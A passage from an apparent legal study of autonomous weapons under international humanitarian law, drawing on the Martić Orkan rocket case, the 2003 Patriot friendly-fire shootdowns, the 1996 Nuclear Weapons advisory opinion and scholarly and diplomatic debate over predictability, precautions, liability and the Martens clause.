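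Martić's lawyers proposed a much smaller ellipse, of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges rejected it because it came with no explanation of how it was calculated, and the error depends on the range. They added that even this ellipse would hardly have made the trial judges' finding unreasonable. That claim is doubtful if the target was as large as the ministry, since most rockets aimed at its centre would have burst above it. The claim is more convincing for a single building, because the bomblets would still have covered two hectares of the surrounding streets.

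### What the judges held about the weapon and its use

The trial judges found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets, "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance". They called it an indiscriminate weapon and found that using it in a densely populated area such as Zagreb would cause severe casualties. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether the city contained military targets.

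Neither court held that firing an Orkan is always unlawful. The appeal judges described the trial finding as one that the army had used the Orkan "as an indiscriminate weapon", and they upheld the finding that it could not hit specific targets "in the circumstances of the case". The army chose the firing range, and the Orkan's error grows with distance, so the same launcher could be lawful at a shorter range against an armoured column on an empty plain. Martić's convictions for this attack were for murder, cruel treatment, inhumane acts and attacks on civilians, none of which requires a forbidden weapon.

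The judges also used the weapon as evidence of what Martić intended. Under ICTY case law, a court may infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. Martić replied that he lacked the military knowledge to judge what an Orkan would do. The judges rejected this, partly because he had led the army and had spoken of rocket attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. News coverage had also shown everyone the effects by the second day.

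### Aim and effects

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Paragraph (a) covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. Paragraph (b) covers attacks using a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and paragraph (c) covers attacks using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

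The same definition binds states outside the protocol. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, relies on military manuals and official statements, including some from India and the United States, and reports no official practice to the contrary. France cast the only vote against Article 51 when states negotiated the protocol, because it feared that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper defence against an invader. It later joined the protocol without a reservation to the provision.

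Article 51(4) governs attacks, while customary rule 71, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces, concerns weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". The ICRC uses the same two tests to identify those weapons, asking whether a weapon can be aimed at a military target and whether its effects can be limited.

The Orkan failed the test of aim when the army fired it from 50 kilometres. Biological weapons are the usual example of failing the test of effects. Even if an air force dropped germs precisely on a barracks, the soldiers would carry the disease into the nearest town. The ICRC says practice suggests that the rule covers weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space, but admits that the rule "begs the question" of what limits the law requires. The bomblet that killed the technician also had an effect that outlasted the attack, but the judges did not base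 their finding on that effect.

Neither test mentions whether anybody understands how the weapon works.

### An opaque weapon that is accurate

Suppose no engineer can explain a loitering munition's classifier, but in thousands of trials, in every kind of weather, the munition has struck only the type of radar vehicle it was built to attack. The judges in Martić's case relied on firing tables, which gave the spread of the rockets, and did not need to know why a particular rocket drifted left. If the munition's trial record is as reliable as those tables, its opacity alone should not make it fail the test of aim. It should also pass the test of effects, because it carries one warhead of known size and searches a known area.

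A user can direct this munition at a "specific" objective without knowing which vehicle it will find, as long as the user knows when activating it that only enemy radar vehicles could set it off. This follows from the ICRC's view that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. If the user had to know the exact vehicle, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, including the guns that defend ships, and the ICRC does not claim that.

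The ICRC would still want the user to know more than the munition's record. It draws a comparison with guided bombs, whose users need to know whether the bomb is guided by laser or GPS, because smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat GPS. If nobody tested the opaque munition against decoys, a commander can learn little from its perfect record about how it would perform against an enemy who has them.

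### A weapon whose errors nobody can foresee

The tank-hunting drone from earlier sections mistakes two in every hundred civilian vehicles for tanks. An Orkan fired at a barracks from 50 kilometres misses more than nine times in ten. Misidentifying a vehicle and missing a target are different errors, but most people would feel safer living near the drone's target.

However, the Orkan's crew knew the size of its error, so they could draw a circle on a map and see whether people lived inside it. Nobody can draw such a circle for the drone, because its errors depend on how its classifier labels vehicles, whose appearance changes with the season. If it classifies every snow-covered harvester in a district as a tank, its owners cannot reliably direct it at tanks there, however accurate it is on average elsewhere.

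The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user doesn't know what, if anything, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. On that view, a commander could rarely use the drone lawfully near civilian traffic. The test of effects adds less here, because the drone's limits confine its errors to one square, one hour and two strikes. Even so, only the ICRC's reading of the rule could make the drone unlawful in itself, and only if its owners normally expected to use it near civilians.

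It would be harder to convict anyone. Suppose the drone destroys a harvester on the first snowy morning of the winter, before anyone knows of the fault. Prosecutors could not infer an intention to attack civilians from the weapon's known effects, as they did with Martić. If the army reads the reports and sends the same drone to the same district the next day, prosecutors have a much better case.

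### A weapon that changes its own targets

The drone that adds trucks to its targets attacks only tanks for its first thirty minutes, so a commander can direct it at tanks by giving it only enough fuel for twenty-five. Flying it for two hours above a busy road would be an indiscriminate attack, because by then it attacks whatever moves. Even on the strictest view of what makes a weapon unlawful in itself, the drone would be unlawful in itself only if commanders had no way to limit its flight and nowhere to fly it without endangering civilians.

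The swarm that retrains itself between sorties is a much better candidate. Its operators cannot direct it at artillery if they do not know what it now recognises as artillery. It also somewhat resembles a disease, because its behaviour develops after release in ways nobody chose. Unlike a disease, it can be recalled, but its operators would need a reason to do so. The army could probably fix the legal problem by freezing the classifier and testing it before each sortie.

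Other weapons that set their own goals would pass both tests. A drone that stops searching for tanks and destroys a bridge instead may hit the bridge precisely, and the bridge may be a military objective. France's definition would forbid that drone, but the rule against indiscriminate weapons would not. The commander might still have breached the duties of proportionality and precaution, because nobody had assessed an attack on the bridge.

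### The scholarly dispute

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and that governments should ban them. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that if the weapons could not meet those standards, customary law already prohibited them. He also thought the report blurred the line between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of otherwise lawful weapons. In his view, a machine that could not tell civilians from soldiers would not be unlawful in itself for that reason alone, because it could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

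Several scholars have taken his side. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called demands to prohibit the weapons per se "misguided". Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argued that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and hold them to a standard that is not part of the rule of distinction. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a machine that never errs, because the law does not require that of gunners either. It is less persuasive when nobody can estimate a weapon's error rate in the place where an army means to use it.

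The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if it is too opaque to understand, predict or explain, either at the legal review or at the time of use. It lists several ways an autonomous weapon can go wrong before its warhead detonates: its makers may have described the target badly, its sensor may measure the wrong thing, or its software may misinterpret the measurement. An unguided rocket has none of these problems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a harvester for a military target can land within a metre of it and still be inaccurate in the sense that matters for this rule.

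The two sides disagree mostly about whether a weapon must be indiscriminate everywhere to be illegal, as Schmitt holds, or only in its normal or expected use, as the ICRC holds. The Martić case does not settle this. The Orkan would be lawful under Schmitt's test, and perhaps under the ICRC's too, since an expert told the court that it was not intended for populated areas. The judges still called it an indiscriminate weapon. Supporters of the ICRC's position can cite that label, while supporters of Schmitt's can cite what the appeal judges said about the circumstances of the case.

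The judges' reasoning fits Schmitt's side a little better, because it depended heavily on how far the rockets were fired and on their use against a city. But his test is a poor guide for a government deciding what to buy, because knowing that a new drone would be lawful in an empty desert doesn't help an army that expects to fight in suburbs.

Crootof, then a doctoral candidate at Yale, took a position between the two in 2015. She argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that armed forces already use some lawfully. But she said that, as a general rule, nobody should authorise them for long unsupervised missions, for unknown territory or for any situation in which they might respond unpredictably. For a commander outside a city, her rule and the ICRC's view lead to much the same result. However, the ICRC would stop the state from acquiring the weapon, while Crootof's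 rule depends on each commander recognising when it might behave unpredictably, which may be hard if the weapon is opaque. The text that states agreed in September 2026 also deals with effects that people cannot anticipate.

### Why so few weapons fail the test

The humanitarian organisation Diakonia notes that few weapons are banned under all circumstances. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons accounts for very few of those bans, partly because whether a weapon is accurate enough depends on the range, the size of the target and what surrounds it. Almost any weapon can hit a large enough target in an empty enough place. Even the German V-2 rocket, which in 1944 could not reliably hit anything much smaller than London, might have been lawful against a very large army in a desert.

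The rule is also fairly recent. Greenwood's *The law of weaponry* describes nineteenth-century codes that prohibited poison, treachery and weapons that cause needless suffering, but the present definition of indiscriminate attacks dates from 1977. International criminal courts also try people rather than weapons, usually after an attack. They can convict someone by examining where the rockets fell, as the ICTY did, without deciding whether the same rockets would be lawful elsewhere.

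Customary international law develops from what states do and say, but governments have reason to be cautious about calling an enemy's rocket inherently indiscriminate, because they may also be condemning weapons of their own. Martić argued that many armies had used weapons similar to the Orkan. The judges dismissed this as irrelevant to his guilt, but it helps explain why those armies' governments had not declared such weapons unlawful.

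States that want to ban a weapon have usually named it in a treaty instead. They did this with biological weapons in 1972 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. In December 2008, two months after the Martić appeal judgment, a convention banning cluster munitions opened for signature. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

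## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the duties of those who attack

Because the rule against indiscriminate weapons bans few weapons outright, the legality of an attack usually depends on what the people who planned and launched it knew and did. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a good test of those people's duties, because a machine had identified the targets. US Army batteries using Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado jet on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all.

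In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon even though someone is watching. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile.

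### The Tornado

The Tornado was flying back from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at night. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains that as the jet began its descent, it met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radars, so the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

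The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply because the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply in a simpler, unencrypted mode might have helped, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but taught them little about false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft around them. They fired, but if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their rules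 of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This delay was meant to give people time to check the target again.

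According to Hawley, interference then produced a false ballistic missile track on a radar. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, which uses its own seeker to find the target at close range, found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

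The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's account, which was different. Operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each site's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how anyone mistook a plane for something so much faster. Hawley's account does explain it. He had studied the accidents for the Army, but he published his account almost fourteen years later. If he is right, the officer did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

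### What the Army knew and what the crews knew

The Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or casualties. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called its operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for the conditions of the war. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

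With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate is dangerous. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in ten thousand for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it will report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the reported missiles will be friendly aircraft. In fact, two of the eleven engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, were wrong. A crew that knew only the error rate per flight could easily have trusted its screen too much.

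The Army had ample warning. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that engineers had not fully fixed the misclassification problem and that information about it had not reached operator training or battle procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley had warned Patriot developers in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, to no effect.

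Training had also made it harder for crews to catch a mistake. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

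Investigators could explain afterwards exactly why the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile, so opaque software was not the cause of the jet's loss. However, the Patriot's crew had not been able to predict that the system would make this error.

### An airliner in the Tornado's place

The rules that protect civilians were not at issue in either shootdown, because both aircraft were military. Distinction, proportionality and precautions do not protect a country's forces from their own side, and Additional Protocol I even defines an attack as violence "against the adversary".

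Suppose, though, that the aircraft descending towards Kuwait had been an airliner carrying 200 people, with a broken transponder, and that it too had met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Such errors do happen. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot alongside the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

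The crew's shot would now count as an attack, because the protocol's definition includes violence in defence. Article 57, on precautions, would require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it became apparent that the target was civilian.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, so its crews would be bound by the customary versions of these duties. The protocol's detailed rules also apply mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is arguably a little looser than "all feasible precautions". Even so, a battery could not lawfully fire at an unidentified aircraft without checking it.

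The crew queried the aircraft and got no answer. They had only a minute and could not easily ask anyone else. They might have waited a few more seconds, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. It would be hard to show that they had neglected a feasible precaution.

The case against their superiors would be much stronger. In the days before the accident, with no missile coming at them, planners could have narrowed the classification criteria, supplied the missing codes, held the battery back until its communications equipment arrived, or routed aircraft away from it. Article 57 applies to planners as well as to whoever fires, and the more a weapon does by itself after activation, the more of the duty falls on planners.

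The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) weighs the military advantage of an attack against the civilian harm it "may be expected to cause". A crew that believes it is shooting at a missile expects no civilian deaths, or only a few from debris, so the rule does not forbid the shot. The rule matters more to an officer who decides to leave a battery in automatic mode under an air route. Suppose that a hundred airliners will pass in a week, each with 200 people on board, and that the battery will shoot down one airliner in ten thousand. The expected loss is two lives. That may not be excessive if the battery protects a crowded port from missiles, though the duty to take precautions would still require the officer to divert the airliners if that were feasible.

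The law does not require this arithmetic, and many officers would dislike reducing a one per cent chance of killing 200 people to "two lives". But the officer cannot weigh the risk, by arithmetic or by judgement, without some idea of how often the battery makes mistakes.

The duty to cancel an attack depends on how much time the operators have as well as what they know. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and the Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so before the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Hawley attributed that judgment to hindsight, because the operators still believed they had fired at a missile.

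People can also be slow to react when the evidence is plain. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, and another missile passed within about 100 feet of a second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed the ship to ask it to stop shooting, and that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ability to cancel an attack is of little use if the people in charge take longer to understand what is happening than the missile takes to arrive.

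### Whether these duties already require predictability

No provision of Additional Protocol I requires a weapon to be predictable, but one argument is that the duties it places on attackers imply such a requirement. Attackers must estimate the civilian harm they expect and use that estimate to decide whether to attack. They cannot do this honestly without good grounds for judging what the weapon will strike, and they may not launch an attack they cannot assess. On this argument, using an unpredictable weapon is unlawful even if it happens to hit only tanks, just as a gunner who fires blindly towards a town breaks the law even if the shell lands on a barracks.

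The ICRC made this argument in the last week of the GGE's negotiations, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes. The ICRC told delegates that rules already in force require people who use a weapon to be able to foresee, direct and limit its effects.

Some of the governments most wary of new law accept much of it. Britain cited Article 57 and told the group that the law applies through judgements about anticipated effects. The United States listed three measures that it considers always necessary, including an assessment of anticipated effects such as expected civilian deaths. In its view, how thorough the assessment must be depends on what is feasible, for example in the time available.

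Israel disagreed with part of the reasoning. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than on how people reach it, and objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. This position has practical appeal, because a weapon that reliably hits only lawful targets does no unlawful harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions, which concerns what people do before and during an attack. An attacker who never tried to verify the target has broken that duty even if the weapon hits only lawful targets.

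Other delegations argued over whether careful thought beforehand is enough. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. It feared that a diligent commander could meet the standard of care "whatever the system was capable of doing". Norway pointed out that Article 57 requires constant care and therefore a fresh judgement when circumstances change. It wanted users to be able to apply that judgement to the weapon. Finland replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it off.

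Finland is right about this, and the law has never required people to recall a shell. But users have to predict more at the start when they can intervene less later. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute. If a weapon will search an area for a day after its last contact with its users, they must be able to foresee, when they activate it, what might drive into that area during the day.

The same argument applies to some weapons that set their own goals. If a drone extends its search into the next valley, the commander's assessment is out of date, unless the commander knew the rule the drone would follow and had checked both valleys. Existing law therefore limits such weapons according to what the commander can foresee, but does not prohibit a weapon merely because it changes its task.

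### Reasonable foresight

The usual reply is that the law has never required certainty. Singapore told the group that the legal standard is prospective and "not of perfect prediction", and Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Ukraine cited the reasonable military commander standard, which it traced to the ICTY. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled Sarajevo, that court considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected.

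The reply is correct, and it refutes the view that every weapon with an unexplained error is illegal. It is a much weaker objection to the argument that the law implies predictability, because a person needs reasonable grounds to reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects. A reasonable commander needs to know roughly how often and in what conditions a Patriot misidentifies aircraft, but not which aircraft it will misidentify.

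Deciding whose information counts is harder. Trusting the system was reasonable given what the Patriot crews had been taught, but not given what the Army's testers had found. If only the knowledge of the person who fires counted, an army could make its attacks more lawful by telling its soldiers less. The better view is that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target includes passing on what the army already knows about the weapon's mistakes, because doing so is nearly always feasible and takes little effort.

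Governments still disagree about the wording. At another sitting that week, according to the United Nations transcript, Britain said that "predictable" and "explainable" have no distinct legal meaning, and wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia and Singapore asked for similar qualifiers. These would fit existing law reasonably well, because the foresight a commander needs varies with the danger to civilians. A requirement that weapons be explainable is harder to derive from the duties of attackers, because a commander may be able to assess an attack with an opaque but well-tested weapon, such as the ship's gun described earlier.

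### What a war crimes charge must prove

A breach of the duty to take precautions is not necessarily a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, two crimes are most relevant to shooting down the airliner. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage expected. The Patriot crew would be guilty of neither, because they believed the airliner was a missile, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

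Their superiors would probably escape liability too. The statute generally requires that a person meant to cause a result or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", and the court's judges have read that phrase to require near certainty. An officer's belief that there was a one per cent chance of shooting down an airliner would fall far short of that.

Additional Protocol I is stricter. Under it, attacking civilians "wilfully" and causing death or serious injury is a grave breach, and so a war crime. In the Galić case, the ICTY held that "wilfully" covers people who knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway (recklessness), but not people who should have known of the risk but did not (negligence). A prosecutor's chances of a conviction could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

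On this definition, fielding a poorly understood weapon is reckless only if the person who fields it knows of the danger. The Patriot crews didn't know because nobody had told them, and the testers, who did know, had no say in where the batteries went. The most plausible defendant would be a commander who had read the test reports, knew that airliners would pass overhead, and put the battery in automatic mode without warning the crew.

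After the Tornado was shot down, no senior commander could plausibly have claimed ignorance of the risk. If they had changed nothing and a battery had then destroyed an airliner, a charge of recklessness would have had some merit. But they put the launchers on standby, and a person who takes a sensible precaution that fails is at most negligent.

The case is less clear when a commander knows only that nobody has tested the weapon in conditions like those of the attack. Some would say the commander already knows of a serious risk. That seems right for a weapon that will target vehicles in a busy town, where mistakes are likely and would be deadly, but too severe for one that will monitor an empty sea. Either way, a prosecutor would want evidence that the commander understood the gap in the tests, and armies do not usually put that understanding in writing.

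Command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, would not fill the gap, because neither an operator who makes an honest mistake nor a machine has committed a crime. Sri Lanka warned the GGE that holding a commander responsible for "algorithmic failure" becomes exceptionally difficult if control is only a technical exercise.

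Nobody seems to have faced punishment for the Patriot accidents. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18, although Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready. Both can be true if the officer's superiors rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The dead pilot's father told reporters that he did not hold "these young men responsible".

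### What the state owes when no one is guilty

A state can be responsible for a violation that no individual could be convicted of. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy in war because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The article also makes the party liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A Hague Convention of 1907 contains nearly the same rule. A government cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that software chose the target. Peru and Mozambique repeated this principle in the final week of talks.

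A claim against the state suits the Patriot's history much better than a criminal prosecution does. A prosecutor must find one person who both knew of the danger and accepted it, while a claim against the state can combine what the testers knew, what the trainers left out and what the battery did, because they all acted for the same army. If the Army could feasibly have told its crews about the misclassifications and did not, the state itself arguably failed to take precautions.

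However, a state owes reparation under IHL only if it has breached the law. If an army tested a weapon properly, trained its crews and took every feasible precaution, the state may owe nothing even if the weapon destroyed an airliner. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. A victim's family may have no court to go to, since the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only with their consent.

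States sometimes settle such cases without deciding who was right. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, relying mainly on aviation treaties. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability, and the case ended before the court could rule on whether the crew should have known the plane was an airliner.

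## The Nuclear Weapons opinion and the legal force of calling a weapon unacceptable

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance", and the Court gave its advisory opinion in July 1996. The Assembly had been condemning the use of nuclear weapons since 1961, but no treaty banned it worldwide. Many governments likewise condemn autonomous weapons that nobody can understand or that set their own goals, and no treaty bans those either. The opinion is therefore the closest precedent on whether such condemnation has any legal effect. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but lawyers give them great weight.

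### What the court decided

Some states objected to the word "permitted" because it suggested that a weapon is illegal until a rule allows it. The International Court of Justice (1996) agreed that weapons need no permission. States outlaw weapons by prohibiting them, so anyone who calls a weapon illegal has to find a rule that forbids it.

Fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice voted on each finding separately. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) gives the results.

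| Finding on the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises it | Unanimous |
| No rule prohibits it comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaches the UN Charter's rules on force | Unanimous |
| It must comply with IHL and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It would generally break the law of war, but the court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the president's casting vote |
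| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations | Unanimous |

The tied vote understates the agreement among the judges. Three of the seven who voted against that finding (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance, so ten of the fourteen thought that using them would at least generally be illegal.

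The court looked first for a specific ban. Older treaties prohibited poison and poisonous gases, but states had understood them to cover only weapons whose main or sole effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Regional treaties kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the South Pacific, but the nuclear powers had reserved a right to use them in some circumstances. The court thought the many treaties limiting nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban, but did not amount to one. It also observed that states had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction by name, as they did with chemical weapons in 1993.

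The court then turned to the general rules of IHL. No government, including the nuclear powers, claimed that these rules did not apply to new weapons. Under these rules, states may never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The court found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with such requirements but could not conclude with certainty that every use would break them.

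Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon could destroy warships on the high seas, or troops in a thinly populated area, with few civilian deaths. Schmitt's argument about the tank formation in a remote desert has the same structure. The court did not reject Britain's argument, but it did not accept it either, because no government had specified when a limited strike would be justified or shown that it would not escalate.

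The court would not call nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance, partly because a state's survival might be at stake and because many states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades. A court might hesitate less over autonomous weapons, since it is hard to argue that any state's survival depends on a drone whose targets nobody can foresee.

The General Assembly could vote to ask the court about autonomous weapons, and no single state could block the request. The answer might disappoint those who asked, because autonomous weapons differ from one another far more than nuclear weapons do. If the question were broad, the court would probably say only that IHL applies, some uses are unlawful, and no general ban exists.

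### Whether condemnation has become custom

For a rule of customary international law to exist, states must follow a general practice, and they must do so because they believe the law requires or allows it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, states this test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, completed in 2018. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this practice has not created a customary rule because nobody thinks the law requires it.

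The clearest evidence of this belief is a government's public statement that custom permits, requires or prohibits something. Calling a weapon unacceptable is not such a statement. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. His use of "should" suggests that it does not yet, and in any case he was not speaking for a state.

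Even an explicit declaration that a weapon is illegal may not make it illegal. In 1961 the General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the UN Charter, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and it later adopted many similar resolutions. The court accepted that resolutions can be evidence of custom, but found that these had attracted too many negative votes and abstentions to establish a customary ban. It also noted that the 1961 resolution argued from general rules, when the Assembly could have cited a specific ban if one had existed.

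Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this did not help show that using one was illegal either. The states that owned them said they had kept the right to use them and had never needed to.

The December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by a far larger majority than the 1961 resolution, but it did not declare any weapon illegal. The International Law Commission treats a resolution's wording as the starting point for judging its legal significance. On that basis, the vote is good evidence that states wanted the talks to finish, but poor evidence that they thought any of these weapons were already illegal.

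The apparent absence of weapons that set their own goals from armies' practice is also weak evidence of a rule against them. Armies have military reasons to avoid such weapons, and the commission does not count restraint that comes only from convenience.

Evidence about weapons that nobody can understand is even harder to collect, because armies rarely publish how their classifiers work or how often they fail. A state's silence about another state's weapon can count as acceptance only if the silent state knew about the weapon and had reason to respond, so silence about a secret classifier is not evidence that other states accept it.

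The best evidence for a customary ban is probably the 2022 paper in which seven European states, including France and Germany, called weapons completely outside human control unlawful under existing law. That is a legal claim, but it covers only part of the problem and has only seven sponsors. The commission requires broad and representative, though not unanimous, acceptance with little or no objection, and it gives particular attention to the states most involved in the activity. Several major makers of autonomous weapons, including the United States and Russia, have not accepted such a rule.

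If a customary rule did emerge, a state that had clearly and consistently objected while it was forming might still be exempt. Governments take care to preserve this option. When 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey made a similar reservation just before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, saying that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging settled rules of customary law.

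### What the Martens clause can do

A lawyer who cannot prove a customary rule may turn to the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed it at The Hague in 1899, during a dispute over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, which had nothing to do with new weapons.

Lawyers read the Martens Clause in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, it reminds states that custom still binds them when a treaty is silent. A wider reading adds that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. On the widest reading, humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful even if no treaty or custom does.

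Both ends of this range had supporters in the nuclear case. Britain took the view that the Martens Clause only points to other rules, while Judge Shahabuddeen held in his dissent that it contains rules of its own (Ticehurst 1997, *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*).

The court's majority called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology and part of customary law. But they used it only to confirm that IHL applies to nuclear weapons. If humanity and public conscience could outlaw a weapon by themselves, nuclear weapons were an obvious candidate, but the majority did not declare them illegal on that basis.

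*The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* raises the further concern that the original wording was a stopgap until states had agreed "a more complete code" of the laws of war. States now have a much fuller code, but they have repeated the clause in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, both protocols of 1977 and the CCW itself, so it is hard to argue that they consider it obsolete.

The Yugoslavia tribunal took a middle position in the *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, when it convicted several Bosnian Croats over a massacre in the village of Ahmići. It held that judges should use humanity and public conscience to interpret a rule that is not strict or precise enough, but that these are not independent sources of law.

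Human Rights Watch (2021) argues that autonomous weapons violate every part of the clause. It says that delegating the use of force to machines would break with established custom, because people have always decided when to use it, and that machines cannot treat anyone humanely because they feel no compassion. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opinion surveys and appeals from Nobel peace laureates, religious leaders, AI experts and companies.

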